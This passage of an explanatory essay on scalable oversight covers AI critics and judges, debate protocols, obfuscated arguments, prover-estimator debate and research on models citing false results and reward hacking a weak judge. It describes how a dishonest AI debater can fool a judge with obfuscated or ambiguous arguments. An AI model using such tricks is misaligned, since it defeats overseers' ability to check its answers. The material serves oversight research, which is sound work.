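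The researchers measured checking by reviewing the judges' written reasoning on correct verdicts, noting, for instance, whether the judge had worked anything out for itself. gpt-oss-20B checked in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. When it had a critic and didn't check, it tended to treat the critic's disagreement as evidence in itself. People can fall into the same habit when they consult a model that is usually reliable.

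The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the critic for Qwen3-4B was less than one point better than its judge. Even a judge that checked everything might have gained little from such critics, so the experiment doesn't establish that they failed to help because the judges stopped checking.

In the successful pairings, the judges' scores were within three points of the critic's own, so a judge that simply took the critic's word would have done about as well. Checking would matter more if the critic often made false claims, but these critics failed to object to wrong answers more often than they invented flaws. We would learn more from pairing a judge that checks carefully with a critic that sometimes lies, and a judge that doesn't check with a very good critic.

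Letting the two sides reply to each other made no measurable difference. In the successful pairings, 94% to 99% of verdicts were the same whether judges saw the whole debate or only the answer and the critic's opening statement. Elasky and colleagues suggest that once a judge has seen the critic's point and is willing to check it, further argument rarely changes the verdict.

This makes sense for these tasks, because a program that gives the wrong output for some input does so whatever its author says in reply. In the debate about a holiday in Bali, by contrast, the reply overturned the objection by adding a fact about expedited passports. Replies may well matter more on questions like that one. They might also be useful in training, which this experiment didn't test.

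Anyone planning to use human judges could test both conditions in advance on questions with known answers, first comparing the critic with people working alone and then watching what people do when they receive a critique. People will probably check less than the best of these model judges did, since a model can work through a thousand programming problems and a paid rater may have only a few minutes for each.

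### Noticing that a critique gives the wrong reason

Elasky and colleagues gave a judge full credit for rejecting a wrong answer, even if the critic had named a flaw that wasn't there. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) makes it possible to test the reason for the rejection as well. It contains long solutions to questions in medicine, law, science, mathematics, programming and Lojban. Some solutions are correct and some are flawed, and most of the flawed ones come with a record of the error. The researchers then tested eight models from 2024 and 2025.

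One of the programming tasks is close to judging a critique. The judge reads a problem, a proposed program, and an argument that the program is right or wrong, then decides whether the argument's conclusion is correct. The best model had an F1 score of 0.97, and human experts scored 0.89. When the conclusion was wrong, the best model also correctly explained what was wrong with the argument 77% of the time, compared with 60% for the experts.

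The best model and the experts both did much worse with arguments that reached the right conclusion for a wrong reason. The model identified the fault in 40% of these arguments and the experts in 26%. Suppose a program crashes on an empty list, and a critic says it is wrong because it sorts the list in the wrong order. A judge who runs the program and sees it crash may well accept the critique, although the sorting is fine.

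These figures are low partly because such explanations are hard to score. Experts often disagreed about what was wrong with an argument, and another model decided whether two explanations matched. Still, the result suggests that it is risky to test human judges only on their verdicts. If judges accept critiques that give the wrong reason, training will reward critics for guessing which answers are bad, and a programmer who trusts such a critique will repair the wrong part of the program.

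A model that gives accurate verdicts isn't necessarily good at explaining them. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at judging whether a solution was flawed, but clearly worse at identifying the flaw.

On the medical questions, the human was often the weaker judge. A clinician who assessed the solutions alone had an F1 score of 0.55 and named the right error in 34% of the flawed ones. The best model scored 0.94 and named the right error in 80%. The human result comes from only one clinician, while the correct labels came from several, and the researchers had deliberately chosen difficult questions. Still, they wouldn't need a weak model to imitate an outmatched human here. They could give clinicians true and false critiques of the same solutions and see which critiques the clinicians accept.

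### A wrong proof that its critic accepted

*First Proof*, a recent series of tests of AI systems, is much harder. It uses problems that mathematicians have solved but not yet published. In *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), two or three specialists refereed each AI-written proof without knowing which system had produced it.

*ProofCouncil* (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the four systems, which used the same model, GPT-5.5 Pro, as both author and critic. The author wrote a proof, the critic reported gaps and errors, and the author revised it. The critic normally had access to the earlier rounds, but a fresh copy without that access also had to accept a proof before the system could submit it as finished. The system produced nothing for one of the ten problems because of a technical fault. The referees judged six of its nine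 proofs correct apart from minor revisions, the best result of the four systems.

The critic went wrong on the eighth problem, which asks whether a symmetry of one mathematical structure extends to a larger structure containing it. ProofCouncil's proof relied on a technical statement about *valuated matroids*, which it presented as a known fact with two citations. One of the cited works proves only a special case, and the other is irrelevant. The referees found that the statement isn't in the literature. They thought it was probably true but would take substantial work to prove, and after some debate they rejected the submission.

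Schmitt and colleagues then gave the proof to GPT-5.5 Pro again and added information in stages:

1. With only the proof, the model partly identified the critical passage as a weak point, but recommended minor revisions.
2. After it saw the human solution, it recognised that the missing part was substantial and recommended major revisions.
3. After it saw the referees' reports, it agreed with high confidence that the proof had not established the central statement and that the citations didn't support it.

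At the start, then, the model had partly found the flaw, and its main mistake was badly underestimating how serious the flaw was, which is a failure of premise 6. A complete solution helped because it showed how much work the missing part required. Recchia and colleagues found something similar on science questions. The model o3 identified the first error 79% of the time when given a correct solution to compare with the flawed one, while the best model without a correct solution did so 69% of the time. A human judge would probably benefit from such a comparison too, but it isn't possible for problems that are still unsolved.

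The final stage is harder to interpret because the model may have checked the referees' criticism and found it correct, or it may have deferred to experts. To tell these apart, Schmitt and colleagues would have needed to show it a false report as well, such as one claiming that a sound step in the proof had no support. The test also involved only one proof, and the model had already seen the human solution, so we can't tell whether the referees' reports would have been enough on their own.

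The critic made the opposite mistake on the third problem. It rejected every version of the proof, although the referees thought the final one needed only minor revisions. That proof settled only some of the cases, so the critic may have applied a stricter standard than the referees did.

On the tenth problem, the critic that remembered the discussion accepted seven intermediate versions, and a fresh critic rejected all seven. The referees agreed that the final proof needed major revisions. A human judge who has followed a long exchange might also accept explanations that a newcomer would question, so it could be worth adding a second judge who hasn't read the exchange. This evidence comes from only one problem, though, and the third problem shows that a critic's rejections can be wrong too.

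ProofCouncil's proofs have since improved. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), ProofCouncil passed nine of ten problems in the third batch in October 2026, although the problems and scoring were different. That score doesn't measure how often its critic still accepts a wrong proof.

False citations were common in the second batch, and some would be much easier than others for a non-specialist to confirm. In one proof, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a result as holding everywhere when it holds only *almost everywhere*, meaning that there may be exceptions on a negligibly small set. Abouzaid and colleagues say that a non-expert would have trouble isolating this error. But once a critic has pointed it out, a judge can look up the cited theorem and find the word "almost". The judge can also see that the difference matters, because the model called the stronger version the key point in its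 proof.

To check the critique of ProofCouncil's proof, the judge would need to understand why one cited paper covers only a special case and the other is irrelevant. The missing fact might still be in another paper, a possibility the referees could rule out because they knew the field.

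## Breaking a hard critique into smaller claims

A non-specialist couldn't have assessed the whole critique of ProofCouncil's proof, but might not have needed to. Suppose the author replies that the missing statement is a theorem in the first cited paper, and the critic answers that this theorem covers only a special case. The judge can check this by reading the theorem's first line. The main reply to cases where a judge can't check a critique is to let the models dispute it until their remaining disagreement is small enough to check.

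### From a code change to a version number

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give an example in which a model has written a code change too large for the judge to read. The dispute might go like this:

1. Answer: the author submits the change and says that it works.
2. Critique: the critic says that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input.
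3. Critique of the critique: the author traces the function line by line on that input and says that it arrives at the right value.
4. The critic objects to one line of the trace, which calls a library (code that other people wrote), and says that the library doesn't do what the author thinks.
5. The author cites the library's documentation.
6. The critic replies that the company runs a different version from the one in the documentation.

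The judge now only has to look up a version number. At each step, the two sides drop whatever they agree on. The judge can ignore the other lines of the trace because the critic would have objected to any wrong line in order to win.

Irving and colleagues would end the debate when one side has nothing to add that could change the judge's mind, rather than as soon as he feels sure. After step 5, he might have felt sure that the author was right. They would also make a debater lose for switching to a new argument, so that the debate follows a single line of argument to its end.

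The judge still has to see why the version number matters. Barnes and Christiano ran debates between people and found that a dishonest debater could give a false impression using only true statements. They changed the rules so that debaters could also dispute whether the statements supported the answer. Dishonest debaters could also say something ambiguous and decide later what it had meant. For AI debaters, they proposed saving a copy of the model when it makes a statement. The opponent can then question the copy, which has no record of the later debate.

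### What unlimited debate could settle

A single critique takes the judge to the second level of a ladder of problems, the Σ₂ form. With the author's reply included, an answer is good if

there is an answer x such that for every critique y there is a reply z with H(q, x, y, z) = 1.

This is the third level. Irving and colleagues point out that a debate of n statements reaches the nth level of the ladder, which complexity theorists call the *polynomial hierarchy*. If the number of statements may grow as fast as some fixed power of the question's length, debate reaches PSPACE, the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve, however long it takes, with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Working out who wins at Go with perfect play is in PSPACE if the number of moves is limited in the same way.

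One example is counting the primes up to 1,024. The right answer is 172, but the author says 173 because he has counted 1,003 as a prime. The judge doesn't want to test a thousand numbers, so the author has to say how many primes are in each half of the range. He says 97 up to 512, which is right, and 76 above that, which is one too many. The critic points to the upper half, the author splits it in two, and the critic again picks the half with the wrong count. After ten rounds, only 1,003 is left. The critic says that it is 17 × 59, and the judge does the multiplication.

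Apart from this, the judge has only checked that the author's numbers added up each time. Twice as many numbers would take one more round, so 300 rounds would be enough for all the numbers up to 2³⁰⁰.

The result assumes that the debaters play perfectly, with no limit on their computing power. In the example, the critic has to know the true count in every half. That is easy up to 1,024, but up to 2³⁰⁰ the best method Irving and colleagues knew of would take about 2¹⁵⁰ steps, which no computer could finish. The result also assumes that the judge is right about the last claim, because the verdict depends on it. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect real models to solve everything in PSPACE.

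### Are critiques of critiques easier to judge?

*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* tested whether judging gets easier with each further level of critique. The researchers recruited 32 graduates, most of them experienced data annotators, and gave them multiple-choice exam questions with up to 20 minutes for each. Some people answered the question directly. Others saw two people's answers and wrote a critique, meaning a comparison that ends in its own answer. At the next level, people saw two critiques along with the original answers, and so on. In a second experiment, the same people judged answers and critiques by two Qwen models, on questions the models answered better than the people did.

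The table shows how often people ended up with the right answer:

| Whose work they judged | No help | Critique | Critique of critiques | One level higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's, English reading | 49% | 58% | 61% | 67% |
| People's, maths | 66% | 83% | 91% | 94% |
| People's, Chinese reading | 72% | 79% | 84% | – |
| People's, figure puzzles | 65% | 75% | 80% | – |
| People's, civil service exam | 70% | 84% | 86% | – |
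| Qwen2.5-7B's, maths | 44% | 53% | 56% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-72B's, maths | 44% | 69% | 70% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-7B's, English reading | 34% | 59% | 67% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-72B's, English reading | 34% | 67% | 64% | 72% |

When people judged other people's work, accuracy rose at every level, and they mostly took no longer. But people at higher levels also benefit from the work done below them, so the researchers compared each level with a majority vote that took about the same total effort. A critique of critiques beat a vote among ordinary critiques by four percentage points in maths, about one to three points on the puzzles and the civil service exam, and almost nothing in the two reading tasks. Each task had 64 questions, so four points is fewer than three questions. Most of the improvement at the second level could therefore have come from having more people look at the question.

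With the models' work, the highest level was worse than the one below it in three of four cases. These drops are also small. The percentages appear to come from sets of 64 questions, so each drop would be one to three questions. The first critique helped a great deal, but the results don't clearly show that people kept improving after the second level.

The experiment also didn't include critiques that the researchers knew to be false, so it doesn't show how well people would reject them. And both critiques came from the same model, which may make the same mistake twice. When Qwen2.5-14B replaced the human judges on harder questions, it found the right answer 55.5% of the time if one of the two answers it saw was right, but only 1.1% if both were wrong. That model is now old, but people would also find it hard to catch an error that everyone below them had made.

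### A flaw that nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano found in their own debates that a dishonest debater can often build an argument that both sides know is wrong, although neither can say where the flaw is. They called this an *obfuscated argument*.

Their simplest illustration is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes. One can know that a number isn't prime without knowing what divides it. If p is a prime other than 2, then 2ᵖ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p. Dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 leaves a remainder of 64, so 91 isn't prime, and the calculation doesn't use its factors, 7 and 13. Such tests are quick even for a 617-digit number, but factoring a number like RSA-2048 takes so long that people use such numbers to protect secret messages.

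Suppose the dishonest debater says RSA-2048 is prime. He picks a number X and claims separately that there is no prime factor below X and that there is none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false, but would have to find a factor to know which. Whichever claim the honest debater challenges, his opponent can split it in two again. He can only guess which half to challenge, unlike the critic in the prime-counting debate, who could pick the bad half ten times in a row.

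Checking steps at random rarely finds the flaw in a long argument. If an argument has 1,000 steps, one of them is wrong, and the judge checks 20, the chance of finding the error is 2%. The other 98% of the time, the judge sees only sound steps, while the debater still insists that there is a mistake somewhere. To have an even chance of finding it, the judge would have to check 500 steps.

The judge can't always side with a debater who says that a long argument must contain a flaw but can't find it. A dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument, so the judge would reject many good ones. But if he accepts every argument in which nobody finds a flaw, he will accept obfuscated ones.

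Premise 2 fails here because the critic can't locate the flaw. If somebody did name a factor of RSA-2048, anyone could confirm it by division, so a better-informed judge wouldn't help. In the drug example, by contrast, the critic named the flaw, but the judge lacked the pharmacology to confirm it.

Barnes and Christiano didn't think factoring itself would cause trouble, because the honest debater could explain to the judge that factors are very hard to find, so nobody should expect him to produce one. They were more worried by their physics debates. For every question they had been studying, they could build an obfuscated argument that they couldn't tell from an honest one.

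They give a recipe. Suppose F is false. The dishonest debater picks a statement A that seems equally likely to be true or false, and makes two claims:

- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these is false. If A is false, the first claim is false, and if A is true, the second is false because F is false. An opponent who knows only that F is false can't tell which claim to attack. A slightly more elaborate version of the trick lets the debater defend each claim in turn, and after ten rounds, one of 1,024 statements is false.

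This greatly reduces the range of questions debate can settle. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters can do only a realistic amount of computing, the judge can trust only answers in a class called MA instead of everything in PSPACE. MA is like NP, except that the judge may use random checks on the proof. On this view, debate can't settle much more than the judge could settle by checking a complete written argument.

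### Writing the whole argument down

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed rules under which an honest debater can win with a realistic amount of computation. In the basic version, the argument's author writes it out in full, in steps a person could judge. The critic names one bad step, and the judge reads only that step. The RSA-2048 trick no longer works because the argument's author would have to rule out every possible factor in writing and could never finish.

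The drawback is that the written argument can be very long. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a later post about this work, points out that a model may reach its answer in far fewer steps than an argument a person could follow would need. If the model needs a million steps and the human version needs the square of that, a trillion, the author would have to write all trillion steps even though the judge would still read only one.

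The same post suggests a way to expose bluffing without writing everything down. The critic multiplies two primes and asks a fresh copy of the author whether the product has a factor in a certain range. If the copy says no when the critic knows there is one, the author can't really answer such questions. This works only if the critic can make up a problem whose answer it already knows, and the post gives examples where nobody can. It is also unclear how similar the test problem would have to be to the one in the debate.

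### Making the author find the mistake

Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) keep the recursion but no longer require the critic to find the flaw. The answer's author, whom they call the *prover*, breaks the answer into smaller claims. The critic becomes an *estimator*, who only says how likely each claim is to be true. The prover then has to pick a claim whose estimate is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. The two repeat this process on that claim, and the judge decides the last one.

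In the RSA-2048 example, the prover says that the number is prime. He divides the numbers up to its square root into four ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these four claims is false, because only the smaller of the number's two prime factors lies below the square root. The estimator doesn't know which claim is false, so he gives each a 75% chance of being true and adds that exactly one is false.

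Suppose that the prover picks a range, says that the estimate is too low, and is paid the difference between the truth (1 or 0) and 0.75. If he is guessing, his average payment is

0.75 × 0.25 + 0.25 × (−0.75) = 0.

Saying "too high" also gains him nothing on average. A prover who has hidden a flaw so well that he can't find it himself therefore gains nothing by hiding it. If he secretly knew the factor, he could win by pointing to the right range and saying "too high". The proof guards against this by giving the estimator access to the prover's abilities and rather more computing power.

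Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can always secure a certain minimum reward if he can answer all the smaller claims and the argument is stable. They also prove that for any dishonest prover, some estimator keeps the prover's average reward below that minimum. If training works as the theory assumes, the prover therefore does best by answering almost all questions correctly.

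The guarantee is about averages, so the judge may still be wrong about a particular question. The extra computing also grows quickly with g, the number of claims per step. It includes a factor of 2³ᵍ, which is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but its method for constructing one requires already knowing the right answers, so developers would have to train an estimator and hope that it comes close.

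### Arguments that survive a few mistakes

The stability condition excludes the most arguments. An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. If each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, then

P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε

for some fairly small number ρ.

Suppose somebody claims that most studies support a drug, and 60 of 90 appear to. The claim is false only if at least 15 of those 60 are wrong, which is a quarter of them, so ρ is 4. If each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the claim has at most a 4% chance of being false, even if the mistakes tend to occur together. In a proof with 1,000 necessary steps, ρ is 1,000. Each step can be 99.9% likely to be right even though the proof is certain to be wrong, which happens when exactly one step is wrong and each is equally likely to be that step.

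The first published version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, and its main theorem was wrong. Chen, Li and Xun found the mistake, corrected it and became co-authors. The July 2026 version contains the corrected theorem.

People who work on debate disagree about how much the result settles. The paper's title refers to avoiding obfuscation, but its abstract claims only that the protocol mitigates it. Barnes and Christiano had asked how a judge could tell obfuscated arguments from honest ones that are just as long and delicate. Prover-estimator debate doesn't give the judge a way to do this, and if the only argument for a true answer is unstable, the honest prover loses. However, Brown-Cohen and colleagues emphasise that the protocol is still safe in such cases, because a dishonest prover gains nothing. They also think people should distrust any argument that depends on many uncertain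 judgements all being exactly right.

Both points are correct, and which matters more depends on how many important questions have stable arguments. Nobody seems to have measured this. Evidence from many independent studies is often stable. Mathematical proofs generally aren't, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving mathematical claims to a proof checker such as Lean. That suggestion doesn't cover fields such as software security, where one overlooked line can make an otherwise secure program vulnerable and there is often no formal proof to check.

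*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, makes this boundary clearer. In its protocol, the critic can win by showing that the author's argument is too sensitive to small errors. If an author says that 50 of 99 papers support a claim, a single bad paper would overturn the majority, so the author loses even if all 50 are sound. Otherwise the critic picks one of the smaller claims at random, using probabilities he can calculate from the argument's structure, and doesn't have to know which claims are false.

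If the author is lying, the critic has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false claim at each level. With ρ = 4 and three levels, the chance of reaching a false claim at the bottom is at least 1 in 64. Over 200 repetitions of the debate, the critic has about a 96% chance of catching the lie at least once. By comparison, checking everything with 99 claims at each step would mean judging almost a million claims. Unlike the earlier guarantee, this one holds for every question, and each side does best by being honest whatever the other side does.

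Li and colleagues also prove that no set of rules can do much better as long as the judge only answers questions about individual claims. For a proof that depends on all of its 1,000 steps, this means checking on the order of 1,000 steps. So if an argument can't be made less sensitive, cleverer debate rules of this kind won't help, and somebody has to check the whole argument or know where the flaw is.

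### Training models to debate this way

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train language models in prover-estimator debate on reading-comprehension questions about long passages. The training failed. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%, and the prover hardly changed. In one printed debate, the smaller claims had little to do with the larger one, and the estimator gave nearly every claim a probability close to 50%.

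Guan and Hou conclude that rewards which favour honesty in theory may not teach models to be honest in practice, and that the small size of their models doesn't explain the failure. Their evidence doesn't support the second conclusion. Their largest model had eight billion parameters and trained for only 120 rounds, and they list model size as a limitation. A model that can't divide a claim into relevant parts can't properly test the protocol. They also kept the debates short and included no obfuscated arguments.

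A simpler use of debate has worked better. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, researchers at Google DeepMind trained models on mathematics problems, with another model as the judge. When they trained a single model on the judge's scores, the scores kept rising, but accuracy soon peaked and fell. Accuracy rose along with the scores when they trained two models to debate. This suggests that an opponent can stop a model from exploiting a weak judge, but we can't infer from it what happens when neither debater can find the flaw.

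### Can smaller claims replace expertise?

In all the theoretical results, the judge evaluates the smallest claims correctly, but a judge without the relevant knowledge may not be able to. Breaking up a critique may therefore only shorten arguments whose steps the judge could have followed anyway.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives a reason for more optimism. Human judgement and a model's reasoning are both computations, and most computer scientists believe that any computation can imitate any other without an astronomical slowdown. If so, whatever a model has worked out can also be broken into steps that a person can judge. But there might be a trillion steps, and if this version of the reasoning is also unstable, the critic can't test it by sampling.

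The drug example shows that debate can sometimes help a judge who knows no pharmacology. If the critic makes the false critique about azithromycin, the author of the treatment plan has every reason to reply that this antibiotic is an exception. Suppose he cites a trial in which volunteers took azithromycin with simvastatin and their simvastatin levels hardly rose. The critic must find something wrong with the trial, and the judge can check whether it tested the right drugs and what it measured. If the critic instead makes the true critique about clarithromycin, the author won't find such a trial. The judge can then reach the right verdict on both critiques, which he couldn't do with only the notes and the critic's word.

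This works because the dispute ends with a fact about a document. If the critic replies that the trial was too small, or that this patient's liver is weaker than the volunteers', the judge needs to know how much that matters. The debaters can cite more studies, but each answer may again depend on something the judge doesn't know.

A smaller claim isn't always easier to judge. Scholze, Stix and Mochizuki narrowed their dispute to one short claim, but most outsiders still can't judge it. To break that claim down further, the debaters would have to use definitions from Mochizuki's theory, and the judge would have to understand those definitions to see how the pieces support the claim.

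Barnes and Christiano expect debate to help less with knowledge that comes from experience, like the doctor's sense that a child is getting worse. But the judge may be able to test a rule learned from many examples without understanding it. Suppose a model's claim is that a pattern in blood tests predicted a disease correctly for 90% of the patients in a million records. The judge can have 100 of those records drawn at random and count how many the pattern got right. If the 90% figure is true, the count will almost never be below 80. Passing this test is a good reason to rely on the pattern for patients like those in the records. For an unusual patient, the judge would need to know why the pattern works, which the records may not show.
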